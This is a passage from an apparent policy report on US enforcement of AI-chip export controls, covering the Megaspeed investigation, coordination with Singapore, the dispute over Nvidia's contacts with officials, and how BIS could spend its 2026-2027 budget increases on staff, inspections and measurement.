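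The Department of Justice (2026) and the Commerce Department set out the main steps in a joint statement dated 17 November. The table adds dates from Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, who gave evidence to Congress in December, and from the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Singapore’s Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd* (2026).

| Date | Step | Whose account |
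|---|---|---|
| 2024 | The Commerce Department notices suspicious activity and opens an investigation | US departments |
| Late 2024 | A US authority asks for records related to Megaspeed | Teter, who did not name the authority |
| February 2025 | Singapore's police and customs service open their own inquiry | Singapore |
| May 2025 | BIS asks Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed | US departments |
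| June 2025 | Nvidia puts Megaspeed on its "no sell" list | US departments |
| 24 June 2025 | BIS makes an end-use check at Megaspeed, and officials interview its chief executive | Both governments |
| After the check | The Justice Department takes the lead in a criminal investigation | US departments, without a date |
| 23 November 2026 | BIS files a rule adding Megaspeed to the Entity List | The rule |

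Accounts differ on when Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed. Teter told two House committees that Nvidia blocked sales in October 2025, four months after the date in the joint statement, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nvidia Lawyer Says He Told Huang Right Away About Megaspeed Sales Block* (2026). The two dates may refer to different restrictions, since EconoTimes mentions questions about whether the "no sell" listing covered Megaspeed's affiliates. The purchases in the trade records run until February 2026, after both dates. A company that Nvidia refuses to supply can still try to buy from server builders and resellers, so BIS shouldn't treat a supplier's own block as a substitute for a legal restriction.

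The Entity List rule names Megaspeed and six other companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand. Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) points out that the rule cites a "significant risk" of diversion but does not state that any diversion occurred. The legal test lets the government act on a risk, so the listing is not a finding that Megaspeed broke the law, and prosecutors would still have to prove a case against it.

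### Singapore's inquiry and its complaint

Singapore's investigators suspected that several companies, including Megaspeed, had made false declarations about server purchases. According to the ministry, Singapore first learned of American interest in Megaspeed on 24 June 2025, the day of the check. The two governments had been investigating the same company for about four months, and at least one of them did not know about the other's work.

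The US departments call the check an "enforcement action" that BIS agents carried out with Singaporean police, while the ministry calls it a voluntary post-shipment verification. Both descriptions could be accurate, because BIS needed the company's consent and the police interviewed the chief executive the same day. Neither government has disclosed the result or said whether the officers saw any servers. The ministry says the companies under investigation had exported the servers through Singapore to Malaysia, so a visit in Singapore may have covered little more than paperwork.

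BIS could not simply have handed the case to Singapore, which does not enforce other countries' unilateral export controls. Singapore's prosecutors need an offence under Singapore law, such as a false statement about where the servers were going. To prove that, the police wanted records from the countries where the shipment began and ended.

Singapore's investigators were particularly interested in Super Micro, the American server maker whose co-founder is awaiting trial in New York. According to the ministry, Super Micro gave limited cooperation, and Singapore asked US authorities for help at a meeting on 7 July 2025. The police repeated the request to the Justice Department and the FBI several times from September. The ministry said in November 2026 that Singapore had still received only "limited information or assistance" about the company.

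Prosecutors are often reluctant to share evidence before they bring charges, so the Justice Department may have had a good reason to withhold it until March 2026, when it charged three people linked to Super Micro. But this would not fully explain why Singapore was still waiting eight months later.

In February 2026 Singapore's police concluded that they had too little evidence that Megaspeed's former chief executive had committed an offence over the declarations. They gave her a stern warning for knowingly providing inaccurate information about her role in the company, and barred her from re-entering Singapore. The police had to decide without much of what they had asked for, though it is impossible to say whether American records would have changed the outcome.

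Prime Minister Lawrence Wong confirmed after the US listing that Singapore is still investigating Megaspeed and six people, according to AsiaOne's *Singapore investigating Nvidia-linked Megaspeed after US blacklisting* (2026). None of the six has been in Singapore since the inquiry began. The US and Singapore have agreed to keep discussing the case, according to The Straits Times' *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026). Singapore has also prosecuted others for fraud against server suppliers. The Singapore Police Force's *Fifth Individual and Two Additional Companies Charged* (2026) announced the latest charges in that case on 13 November.

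BIS could agree with Singapore, Malaysia and other transit countries on a named contact in each agency and a deadline for answering requests. A refusal within 30 days would help foreign police more than a year without a reply, because they could then look for the evidence elsewhere.

### The dispute over contact with Nvidia

In November 2026, news reports alleged that Nvidia's contacts with senior officials had affected the US investigation. Most of the allegations come from unnamed officials, and no court or inspector general has made findings on them.

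*Commerce halted its Megaspeed probe after Nvidia’s lawyer stepped in* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarises a New York Times report about an email that Teter sent to BIS agents in August 2025, reportedly saying that Kessler, the Under Secretary, had given Nvidia permission to contact them about the case. The agents declined a meeting and forwarded the emails to Kessler, who told them to keep following procedure strictly. Some officials reportedly thought that the contact broke procedure and could taint the case.

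YAC News reports that investigators received two further instructions in 2025. The first was to clear all contact with Nvidia through Kessler, and the second was not to name Megaspeed in communications outside the department. The first reportedly came weeks after Teter telephoned Kessler. The Commerce Department has not said who gave that instruction.

A BIS spokesman replied that the bureau "conducts all enforcement strictly by the book" and that enforcement was at an all-time high. A Commerce official said that Kessler had not directed the agents to share information with Nvidia. Nvidia said Teter had contacted the department to provide information, understand the rules and help stop illegal shipments. The two departments issued their joint statement to correct what they called inaccurate reporting. It credits the "excellent work" of the Commerce Department under its Secretary, Howard Lutnick,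 but does not mention either reported instruction.

YAC News cautions that the order of events does not show that the call caused the instruction, or that the instruction changed any decision. A single channel can have an innocent purpose, such as preventing agents from sending a company conflicting requests or accidentally revealing evidence. It could also badly slow a case when the company holds the sales records. The case file should settle much of this, because it would show how many requests Kessler received, how long he took over each and whether he refused any.

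The transfer to the Justice Department can also be read in different ways. Some headlines present it as the end of an investigation that Nvidia had disrupted. But according to the same reports, the Justice Department asked BIS to pause, and the Justice Department's own criminal inquiry continued. CBS News' *Lutnick, deputies impeded probes into Nvidia chip smuggling, insiders say* reports a separate allegation that cases "died inside Commerce" and that Commerce investigators turned to the FBI. If that is true, moving a case to the Justice Department may have helped it continue.

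Attorney General Todd Blanche said on 6 December that the Justice Department was not investigating Lutnick (EconoTimes, *Blanche Denies Justice Department Probe Into Lutnick Over Nvidia Export Controls*, 2026). His denial does not settle whether anyone delayed the case. Blanche also said that Nvidia was outside the current criminal inquiry, though its employees could face charges if new evidence emerged (EconoTimes, *Blanche Says Nvidia Employees Could Face Charges if New Evidence Emerges*, 2026).

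Members of both parties in Congress have requested information. Brett Guthrie, the Republican chairman of the House Energy and Commerce Committee, asked Nvidia, Lutnick and Kessler for briefings on 18 November. Two House Democrats, Sydney Kamlager-Dove and Gregory Meeks, asked Lutnick for records of Nvidia's contacts with officials by 1 December, according to EconoTimes' *House Democrats Seek Nvidia Records in Megaspeed Export Probe* (2026). The senior Democrats on the Senate Finance and House Ways and Means committees opened a broader inquiry into the administration's dealings with Nvidia (Law360's *Top Dems Launch Probe Into Trump Admin's Nvidia Dealings*). Lutnick is due to testify to the Senate Banking Committee on 17 December.

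### Which delays more staff would have shortened

The public dates are too rough for a full explanation of the delays, but they show where most of the time went.

| Interval | Length | Likely causes | Would more BIS staff have helped? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening of the case to BIS's request for Nvidia's sales records | 4 to 17 months | Caseload, early evidence-gathering | Probably |
| Records request to on-site check | Under 2 months | Ordinary preparation | Very little |
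| Singapore's first request for help to its public complaint | 16 months | Coordination, perhaps the secrecy of a criminal case | Hardly; it needed action by the Justice Department and the FBI |
| On-site check to Entity List | 17 months | Decisions by senior officials and several agencies, perhaps the criminal case | Hardly |

Extra agents and analysts could have made the most difference early in the investigation. BIS agents had an average of 26 cases each in 2025, so a file could easily have waited weeks for attention. But a US authority had already asked for records in late 2024, which suggests that the case was not idle for the whole period. More staff might also have analysed Nvidia's records faster after receiving them.

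A criminal investigation can slow civil action for good legal reasons. Two sets of investigators interviewing the same witnesses may collect conflicting statements, which a defence lawyer can exploit. Grand jury secrecy also limits what prosecutors can pass to BIS for a civil case. The government would have until June 2029 to bring a case over a violation in June 2024, so it still has time.

None of this prevents BIS from listing a company while prosecutors work. Prosecutors sometimes ask for a delay to avoid alerting a suspect, but Megaspeed knew about the investigation once BIS visited it and officials interviewed its chief executive. A listing could still have complicated the case, for example by making witnesses less willing to talk. Nobody has publicly said that the Justice Department asked for a delay on these grounds.

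Senior officials have given hints but no explanation of why the listing took so long. Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026) collects their remarks. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 13 November that "Commerce has the pen", and three days later President Trump said of Lutnick, "He might have delayed it".

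The delay may not have been specific to Megaspeed. *US Adds Megaspeed to Trade Blacklist in Nvidia Chip-Smuggling Scandal* (Faisal, 2026) cites a Reuters report that the listing was the first addition to the Entity List since October 2025. A gap of about 13 months affecting every kind of export suggests a general policy or a wider blockage. Still, BIS filed the rule within two weeks of the first detailed reports about the investigation, so a staff shortage probably did not cause the delay.

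Congress could learn a lot from four dates: when an official first proposed listing Megaspeed, when the other agencies received the proposal, when they voted, and when anyone asked for a delay. If nobody wrote the proposal until November 2026, investigators or their managers may have been slow, but if it was ready in July 2025, more investigators would have made no difference.

### Protecting future investigations

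BIS needs Nvidia's technical knowledge and sales records, so a ban on contact between the company and senior officials would be unworkable. In *What Nvidia's Top Lawyer Told Congress About China Chip Sales*, Evans (2026) reports that Nvidia's top lawyer, Teter, testified that a senior Commerce official had asked him to help work out the terms on which Chinese companies could buy advanced chips. If Commerce negotiates policy with a company while investigating that company's customer, it has to keep the two sets of discussions separate.

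A written rule could do this without much bureaucracy:

- **Cases go to the case team.** A senior official who gets a call about an investigation refers the caller to the agents or their lawyers, and discusses only general policy.
- **Officials log every contact.** They record the date, the caller and the subject within two working days, and the agents put a copy in the case file.
- **Limits on investigators are in writing.** Anyone who restricts whom the agents may contact signs the instruction, gives a reason and sets an end date.
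- **Records requests have a time limit.** If a supervisor does not approve or refuse a request within five working days, the agents can send it.

The Under Secretary needs such a rule more than most officials because he would make the final decision if a civil case went to a hearing. If he had spoken privately with an interested company, the losing side could have grounds to challenge his decision, even if nothing improper had happened. The rule would also protect officials from false accusations, since they could show the log.

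Under the EAR, the End-User Review Committee normally has to vote on an Entity List proposal within 30 days after its Commerce Department chair circulates it. The committee includes the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy departments and sometimes the Treasury. No general deadline covers the time before the proposal is circulated. Under the 2022 policy on blocked checks, BIS could list a company within about four months if the company's government prevented a visit. BIS had no comparable deadline for acting against a company that allowed the visit and gave it reasons for suspicion.

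BIS could give its staff 60 days after an unfavourable check to propose a listing or record why they had not. The Justice Department could ask in writing for postponements of 90 days at a time, and a senior official would have to approve each one. A deadline for making a decision is safer than one for listing the company, because officials under time pressure might list an honest business as a precaution. Removal is slow because the committee can add a company by majority vote but must agree unanimously to remove one.

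The Commerce Department's inspector general could check whether officials follow these rules by reading the contact log and sampling cases that stayed open for more than a year. A review of the Megaspeed case would also need the Justice Department's inspector general, because each inspector general can examine only one side of the transfer. They could review emails, calendars and approvals now, without interviewing witnesses in the criminal case, and brief the committees privately until that case ends. Inspectors general usually can't compel people outside the government to testify, so Congress would still have to question Nvidia.

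## Spending the budget increases of 2026 and 2027

Congress gave BIS $235 million for fiscal 2026, $44 million more than for 2025, according to a summary by the House Appropriations Committee Democrats. President Trump has asked for $450 million for 2027. BIS's budget covers all its work, including tariff investigations and firearms cases, so the effect of these increases on monitoring chips in foreign data centres depends on whom BIS hires and what work its managers assign them.

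| | Fiscal 2026 | Fiscal 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| President's request | $303 million | $450 million |
| House committee's bill | $303 million | $450 million |
| Senate committee's bill | $211 million | Apparently none yet |
| Enacted | $235 million | None by early December 2026 |

In its *Budget Estimates, Fiscal Year 2026*, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) asked for an increase of $112 million. Of this, $106 million was for 226 posts in Export Enforcement and $6 million for 19 engineers and other technical staff. The House committee agreed to the whole increase and the Senate committee to $20 million of it. BIS received about two-fifths of the increase it requested.

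Most of the extra money seems to have gone to Export Enforcement. The unit grew from $86 million and 247 positions in 2024 to $122 million and 299 positions in 2026. Kessler told Congress in July that it had 25 officials overseas, compared with 12 export control officers in mid-2025. Some of the 25 may be analysts, and he did not say how many of the posts were filled.

### The 2027 bill in Congress

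The House Appropriations Committee approved the full $450 million by 32 votes to 28 on 13 May (*Committee Approves FY27 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Act*, 2026) and sent the bill to the full House two days later. The Senate committee does not appear to have published a figure for BIS, and its low figure for 2026 is a reason for caution about expecting the full amount. If Congress again granted two-fifths of the requested increase, BIS would get about $320 million.

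A stopgap law is funding the government at existing levels until 11 December. *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms* (Trapnell, 2026) quotes a Republican senator who expects another stopgap to last until February or March. The White House wants exceptions for some programmes, but BIS is not among those Trapnell lists. If a stopgap lasted until 31 March, BIS could not begin most of the new hiring until halfway through the fiscal year.

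### Reconciling the counts of new staff

News reports and law firms give very different numbers of new staff for 2027. Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *BIS Seeks Significant Funding Increase for FY 2027* treats all 1,077 positions as additions, though most already exist. Legis1 reports more than 300 new enforcement officers. Roll Call's *Lutnick urges boost for trade enforcement at BIS* (2026) gives 290 agents and 23 support specialists, costing nearly $152 million. The budget submission, as Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg quote it, adds 57 positions to generate leads and prosecute cases.

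These figures fit together: 290 + 23 + 57 = 370, which is exactly the rise from 299 to 669 positions that Kessler described.

| Number | What it counts |
|---|---|
| 1,077 | Every position at BIS in 2027, old and new |
| 669 | Every position in Export Enforcement |
| 370 | New positions in Export Enforcement |
| 313 | New agents (290) and their support staff (23) |
| 57 | New analysts and others who develop leads and cases |
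| 40 | Extra officials overseas, from 25 to 65 |
| 38 | New engineers, who would work in Export Administration |
| 40 | New analysts for tariff investigations |

The 40 new officers abroad seem to be among the 290 agents, because the 370 posts are too few to include them separately. BIS would therefore gain about 250 agents at home.

The enforcement total is also in dispute. *BIS Budget Request (FY2027)* (Torres, 2026) puts it at about $255 million, while Kessler puts it at $301 million. Kessler's figure is safer to use because he runs BIS and was testifying about its budget.

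### What Congress has reserved

Officials have cited AI chips to justify both increases. Kessler linked the 2026 request to the global AI race, according to Axios' *BIS head defends budget hike request* (2025), and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told the House in April 2026 that BIS was the "key defense" against China's efforts to get America's best chips. But BIS is not required to spend the money on work related to AI chips. The BIS paragraph in the House Appropriations Committee's *Making appropriations for the Departments of Commerce and Justice, Science* (2026) does not mention AI chips or data centres, and does not divide the $450 million between BIS's units.

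Committee reports can be more specific than bills. For 2026, the House Appropriations Committee's *House Report 119-272* reserved $2 million for export control officers in Taiwan and Finland. In the report's paragraph on AI, the committee discusses sales rather than monitoring and urges BIS to be careful about limiting exports to allies.

The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Senate Report 119-44* comes closer. It mentions "artificial intelligence-enabling chips" in a request for a plan to reward whistleblowers. But that plan is one of eight reports, plans or briefings that the committee wanted from BIS. The other seven, on subjects such as Chinese lidar and gene-edited crops, would take up staff time without helping to monitor AI chips.

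These were committee positions, and the final 2026 law may have changed them. According to the Congressional Record (2026), a separate explanatory statement governs how agencies divide the money, so an auditor should check that statement before treating the $2 million as binding.

BIS managers can choose which agents work on AI chips and which sites officers visit, but they have less freedom to move money between programmes. Under the House committee's 2026 report, a department has to make a formal request before it increases a programme by more than $500,000 or 10 per cent, whichever is less. The same applies to hiring contractors for work that federal employees do now. If a manager found in June that BIS needed engineers more than agents, the department would have to make a formal request before moving $5 million from one to the other.

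Congress could reserve part of the money for inspecting AI chips in foreign data centres and require BIS to report how much it spent on them. Requiring a fixed number of inspections would work less well, because officers could meet the target with short visits.

### What a post costs

The requested increase for Export Enforcement is $179 million for 370 posts, or about $484,000 each. This is far more than a salary, so it probably also has to cover benefits, training, vehicles, computers, office space and travel.

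The table gives the same calculation for each group. The costs for tariff analysts come from Sheppard Mullin's *More Guards, No Guides* (2026).

| Group | Increase | New posts | Cost per post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export Enforcement, 2026 request | $106 million | 226 | $469,000 |
| Export Enforcement, 2027 request | $179 million | 370 | $484,000 |
| of which agents and support staff | $151.9 million | 313 | $485,000 |
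| of which analysts | about $27 million | 57 | about $475,000 |
| Engineers, 2027 request | $11.7 million | 38 | $308,000 |
| Tariff analysts, 2027 request | $19.8 million | 40 | $495,000 |

Tariff analysts cost more per person than agents, which is odd because agents need guns and cars. The analysts' figure may include contracts or computer systems, and a congressional committee could ask whether it does.

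An officer abroad costs more than the average, though BIS doesn't give a figure. The 2026 request listed $19.5 million for overseas enforcement, or $650,000 for each of the 30 planned officers. The 2025 request included $8 million for six new posts and the offices in Finland and Taiwan, which suggests more than $1 million per officer. For planning, $1 million seems reasonable. At that rate, the 40 extra officials would cost $40 million, and the other 273 agents and support staff would cost about $410,000 each. Export Enforcement now has almost exactly $410,000 per position, so the assumption fits the request.

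### How many data centres 40 more officers could inspect

In 2025, export control officers averaged about 135 checks each, or one every day and a half if an officer works 200 days a year. Forty more officers working at the same pace would add about 5,400 checks a year.

They could not inspect data centres at that pace. Confirming that a machine tool is in a workshop may take an hour, but testing a random sample of 59 chips takes about ten hours, and testing a sample of 299 takes about fifty. Examining the customer records takes additional time.

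The estimate below assumes that each new officer spends 100 days a year on data centres and the rest on other goods and on work with local governments. Together, the new officers would have 4,000 days for data centres.

| | Short inspection | Long inspection |
|---|---|---|
| Work on site | Two people for one day; 59 chips | Two people for four days; 299 chips and customer records |
| Travel | One day each | One day each |
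| Preparation and report | 2 days | 5 days |
| Total officer days | 6 | 15 |
| Inspections a year by 40 officers | about 670 | about 270 |

Even 270 thorough inspections a year would cover two-thirds of the 400 foreign sites in the earlier example. Ten officers who did nothing else could make about 130. BIS can therefore run a serious inspection programme for AI chips without assigning all 40 officers. It would have to protect the time of those it does assign, because an officer whose manager expects 135 checks a year will avoid an inspection that takes fifteen days.

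Hurried checks can also do harm. According to a proposed amendment published by the House Rules Committee (2026), failed or inconclusive checks can lead BIS to put people on watch lists by mistake.

The officers' locations matter as much as their number. In mid-2025 BIS had officers in Beijing, Hong Kong, New Delhi, Singapore, Frankfurt, Istanbul, Dubai, Ottawa, Helsinki and Taipei. Of the five countries it now treats as high-risk for chip diversion, only Singapore had an officer. Unless BIS has since posted officers to the other four, Kuala Lumpur would be a good first choice for a new post, followed by Jakarta, Bangkok and a city in Brazil.

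### Ways to spend an extra $40 million

The comparison below uses the costs per post worked out above, BIS officials' estimate of $100 million for fully replacing the data systems, and Avellar and Grunewald's estimates for location checks.

| Use | What $40 million buys | Main benefit | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officers abroad | 40 for a year | They can enter sites and build relations with local officials | Slow to post, and they need permission to enter |
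| Agents at home | About 97 for a year | They can subpoena American sellers and build cases | They see little of what happens inside a foreign site |
| Analysts | About 84 for a year | They find suspicious buyers before anyone travels | They need better data than BIS has |
| Data systems | Two-fifths of a full replacement | Every other group works faster | Earlier government projects of this kind failed |
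| Engineers | About 130 for a year | They can test chips and explain them in court | BIS could not use so many at once |
| Location checks | Firmware and about three years of landmark servers, at the high estimate | They cover thousands of sites every week | Someone still has to follow up alerts |

BIS should divide the money among several rows rather than spend it all on the best one. It had 33 technical staff supporting enforcement in 2025, so ten more who understood AI servers would make a big difference, but the hundredth such hire would have little to do. The groups also depend on each other. Forty officers with no record of where chips should be would visit the wrong places, and even a perfect database would not show that the servers in a warehouse were replicas.

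A mixed programme might look like this:

| Item | Number | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Officers abroad who work only on AI chips | 12 | $12.0 million |
| Analysts to keep the chip record and choose sites | 15 | $7.1 million |
| Agents at home to follow up what they find | 12 | $4.9 million |
| Engineers to join inspections and test chips | 13 | $4.0 million |
| Chip registry and links to licence and export data | | $8.0 million |
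| Trial of location checks | | $3.0 million |
| Interpreters, test equipment and extra travel | | $1.0 million |
| **Total** | **52** | **$40.0 million** |

With 200 days each, the 12 officers could make 160 long inspections a year or 400 short ones. They could make more if the engineers supplied the second person on each team. Data systems get a fifth of the money because the analysts and officers need them to do their jobs well.

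Several events would justify changing how BIS divides the money. If Congress passes the Chip Security Act and chip makers pay for location checks, BIS should move the $3 million to staff who follow up alerts. If Malaysia or Indonesia refuses visits, BIS should post fewer officers there and use location checks and seller records instead. If hundreds of companies apply for remote access licences in February, BIS will need engineers in licensing first. If the first hundred inspections find almost no diversion at randomly chosen sites, BIS could inspect fewer sites and spend more on pursuing brokers and shell companies.

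If the increase is smaller, BIS should start with the chip record, a few analysts and three or four officers in south-east Asia. BIS could then learn within a year how long an inspection takes, which would make the next budget request much easier to judge.

### How fast BIS could hire

The 2027 request would more than double Export Enforcement in a year. Between 2013 and 2024 the unit gained 76 positions, and it struggled to keep all of them filled. Recruits usually need a security clearance, which can take months. New agents also need about three months of basic training in criminal investigation, and then have to learn export law.

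BIS allowed for some of this delay in 2026. It asked for 226 enforcement posts but expected only 176 full-time years of work from them in the first year, which implies that each post would be vacant for nearly three months on average. That estimate looks optimistic for so many hires.

Turnover makes growth much slower. Suppose that Export Enforcement has 280 people and hires 150 a year, about twice as many as it added in total over the eleven years to 2024. It would reach 669 people in the fourth year if 8 per cent of its staff left each year, but not until the sixth if 16 per cent did.

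| End of year | 8% leave each year | 16% leave each year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 408 | 385 |
| 2 | 525 | 474 |
| 3 | 633 | 548 |
| 4 | 732 | 610 |
| 5 | | 662 |
| 6 | | 706 |

Opening ten or fifteen overseas posts a year seems more realistic than opening all 40 at once. An officer who works alone in Jakarta has to know the job already, so BIS would fill most of the posts with experienced agents. It had only about 150 criminal investigators in mid-2025, and sending 40 of them abroad would take away more than a quarter of the people who train recruits and handle the hardest cases. Each new post also needs the ambassador's agreement and a secure desk in the embassy. Once all 40 posts were filled, BIS would need to replace about 22 of its 65 overseas officials every year, assuming three-year tours.

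BIS could hire slowly without wasting the money. Under the House bill, $180 million of the $450 million would stay available until BIS spent it. The other $270 million would expire at the end of the fiscal year, but that is only $35 million more than BIS's 2026 budget. BIS could therefore save most of the increase for later years or spend it on computer systems. However, members of Congress may see a large unspent balance as proof that BIS asked for too much.

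More agents would shorten the queue of cases, though perhaps by less than BIS expects. In its 2026 request, BIS predicted that 193 more agents would cut the average caseload from 23 to between 6 and 10. If 150 agents have 23 cases each, there are 3,450 cases, and 343 agents would have about 10 each. That is the top of the predicted range, and the average would be higher if the additional officers and analysts found new cases, as BIS is hiring them to do.

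Engineers could become the next bottleneck. BIS wanted one engineer for every five investigators, because engineers decide whether an item needed a licence and testify in court. The 2027 budget request includes 38 engineers for 290 new agents, or one for every seven or eight.

### Licensing and help for exporters

Enforcement would take most of the 2027 increase, and none of it appears to be for processing licence applications faster. Sheppard Mullin, a law firm that advises exporters, points out that the request does not mention the backlog of applications or better guidance for companies. It also cites reports that BIS told licensing staff not to discuss cases informally with applicants and held up some licences in 2025.

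Export Administration's 218 employees handle over 30,000 licence applications a year according to Dorsey, or more than 45,000 in 2024 according to the amendment published by the House Rules Committee. Not all of them review licences, so the average reviewer handles more applications than either total divided by 218. BIS has since added licence requirements for five countries and for remote access. The 38 engineers could help with technical questions, but BIS wants them mainly to support enforcement cases.

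This affects monitoring as well as exporters' profits. An honest data centre company that waits eight months for a licence may lose its customers to one that never applied. Companies also break complicated rules by accident, and a call to BIS can prevent a violation that would later take an agent weeks to investigate. The Senate committee recognised this in its 2026 report and told BIS to keep up its outreach to small and medium-sized exporters.

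BIS could also reduce the backlog by requiring fewer licences. In its 2026 request, it planned to drop unnecessary requirements and have staff concentrate on the riskiest transactions. That could work without more money, but the November rule on remote access increased the number of licences required. A modest compromise would be to spend $3 million of the 2027 increase on about ten licensing staff for AI chips and publish how long applications take.

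### Would new agents pay for themselves?

According to Sheppard Mullin, Lutnick has claimed that the fines an agent brings in each year are worth three to ten times what the agent costs. BIS made a similar argument in its 2026 request, which put average penalties since 2012 at over $3.3 million per agent per year. That would be nearly seven times the cost of a new post.

The average hides enormous swings. The table divides each year's penalties by 150, the approximate number of investigators in mid-2025.

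| Period and source | Penalties | Per investigator | Compared with a $484,000 post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fiscal 2024, 2026 request | about $11.5 million | $77,000 | 16% |
| 2024, Kessler | $16 million | $107,000 | 22% |
| 2025, Kessler | $324 million | $2.2 million | 4.5 times |

Lutnick's claim fits the 2025 figure but not the 2024 figures. When annual penalties are high, one or two companies pay most of the money. BIS imposed over $258 million in civil penalties in the first six and a half months of fiscal 2026, $252 million of it on Applied Materials.

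BIS's long-run average of $3.3 million in penalties per agent per year should be checked. If BIS had 120 agents on average, penalties would total about $4.75 billion over the 12 years. The two large cases named in the request, $1.19 billion against the Chinese telecoms company ZTE and $300 million against Seagate, make up less than a third of that. BIS should publish the full list of penalties, showing how much of each belonged to other agencies and how much the companies paid.

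Lutnick's claim also assumes that new agents would bring in as much as existing ones. To bring in three to ten times their cost, 290 agents would have to generate about $420 million to $1.4 billion a year in extra fines, or between two and six more settlements the size of Applied Materials' every year. More agents would surely find more violations, but the number of large companies that break the rules on that scale is limited, and it should fall if enforcement works.

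Cases against AI chip smugglers are a particularly poor source of income for BIS, because the shell companies that buy the chips rarely have assets it can collect. If agents had to fund their work from the money they collect, they would raise more by investigating a large American exporter with weak paperwork than a broker in Malaysia. The proposed whistleblower rewards would reduce the proceeds further, though under the House bill they would apply only to cases worth more than $1 million, according to FDD Action's *Action Alert* (2026).

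Even an agent whose cases bring in more in fines than the agent costs would not add to BIS's budget. Civil penalties go to the Treasury's general fund, and most federal criminal fines go to a fund for crime victims. The House bill for 2027 lets BIS keep payments for materials and services it provides, but not fines. Fines may still reduce the cost to taxpayers in some years.

The better argument for more agents is that they would prevent diversion. Prosecutors in the Super Micro case allege that smugglers diverted $510 million of servers in a few weeks. If the US government believes such shipments endanger national security, stopping them is worth paying for even if no one is fined.

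### Charging fees

Congress could instead make the companies that profit from chip exports pay for some of the monitoring. Other agencies already charge such fees. The House Appropriations Committee's *Fiscal Year 2027 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill* projects that fees will cover all of the patent office's $5.16 billion budget. The Drug Enforcement Administration expects $676.4 million in fees for its programme against the diversion of controlled drugs. The drug programme is a close parallel, because companies that legally handle a risky product pay to help prevent its diversion.

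BIS could not start charging fees on its own, because the 2018 Act forbids them for licence applications and BIS would need permission from Congress to keep the money. The sums would be small for the industry. Raising $40 million from 45,000 applications of every kind would take about $890 each, but most of those applicants have nothing to do with AI chips. If exporters sold a million controlled chips a year, a number chosen only for illustration, a fee of $40 per chip would raise the same amount. The fee on a $300,000 server with eight chips would be $320, or about 0.1 per cent of its price.

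The Constitution forbids taxes on exports, which limits how Congress could design the fee. In 1998 the Supreme Court struck down a harbour charge on exporters because it was based on the value of their cargo rather than the services they used. A fee set as a percentage of chip sales would probably fail for the same reason. A fee for the actual cost of an inspection should be safer.

An officer costs $1 million a year and works 200 days, which comes to $5,000 a day, so a fifteen-day inspection would cost $75,000. The hardware at the site with 500 servers is worth about $150 million, so the inspection would cost 0.05 per cent of its value. BIS could collect this money from the exporter when it grants a licence, since it has little power to bill a foreign company.

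Fees would make BIS's income depend on the trade it is meant to restrict. If BIS needed Nvidia's fees to pay its staff, it might hesitate to refuse a large sale, and a drop in exports could force it to lay off officers while smuggling was growing. Congress could reduce both risks by paying permanent staff from the regular budget and using fees only for travel, testing and outside auditors.

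## Measuring whether the monitoring works

If Congress pays for 40 more officers abroad, BIS will carry out more checks and probably bring more cases. Both numbers could rise even if smugglers move as many chips to China as before. To judge the programme, Congress and auditors need figures that track the amount of diversion, and BIS publishes almost none.

### The figures BIS publishes

The table gives BIS's main figures. Penalties and indictments are for calendar years, and checks are for fiscal years.

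| Figure | 2024 | 2025 | Why it can change when diversion does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civil penalties | $10 million | $108 million | One large settlement |
| Criminal fines, forfeitures and restitution | $6 million | $216 million | The timing of court cases |
| Indictments | 112 | 162 | Prosecutors' priorities; cases about other goods |
| End-use checks | over 1,440 | 1,840 | Shorter visits or easier sites |

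In July 2026 Kessler told Congress that total penalties had risen more than 18-fold, from $16 million to $324 million. Cadence accounts for most of the rise in civil penalties. It paid the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) $95 million in 2025, or 88 per cent of that year's civil total. Mondaq puts the company's whole settlement, including the Justice Department's part, at more than $140 million. BIS's review of 2024 lists a $5.8 million penalty on TE Connectivity, which was more than half of that year's civil total. Without these two cases, civil penalties tripled from about $4 million to $13 million, whereas the published civil total rose elevenfold.

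TE Connectivity had reported its own violations, so its penalty is no evidence that BIS can detect them. Penalties also come long after the violations. BIS generally takes four to five years to investigate and close a case, according to the Commerce Department's Office of Inspector General. Some of the 2025 penalties, including Cadence's, therefore concern sales made before the chip controls existed. BIS had closed only seven of 290 cases about Russia and Belarus that it opened in fiscal 2022 and 2023, too few for the Inspector General's auditors to judge how BIS handles such cases.

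Penalties can rise because prevention has got worse. CSIS notes that government training and outreach have slowed, which could lead to more accidental violations. But BIS answered 35,516 phone and email enquiries from exporters in fiscal 2025, nearly 4,800 more than the year before, so not all of its help has declined.

Indictments cover cases of very different sizes. BIS's convictions in fiscal 2025 include that of a man who filed false export papers for a stolen-vehicle operation. His case counts as much in a yearly total as one involving $2.5 billion of AI servers.

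The number of checks means little unless we know how much there was to check. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General found that BIS selected 642 of 9.3 million exports to China and Hong Kong for post-shipment verification between fiscal 2020 and 2024, or about 7 in every 100,000. BIS objected to a similar comparison in the Russia and Belarus audit because most American exports are outside its jurisdiction and many, such as farm goods, pose little risk. That objection is fair, so for AI chips the checks should be compared with the computing power of all controlled chips abroad, a figure that BIS does not publish and may not know.

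The law requires the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) to report each year on how its controls have addressed threats to national security. In its report for fiscal 2025, BIS wrote that the controls had ensured that sensitive items "were not diverted to parties of concern". It gave no figures to support this, and in the same report it described the Super Micro case as the largest semiconductor smuggling case ever. The inspector general's auditors concluded in May 2026 that BIS had "no real ability to measure" how much its checks improve compliance.

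### How many chips have reached China

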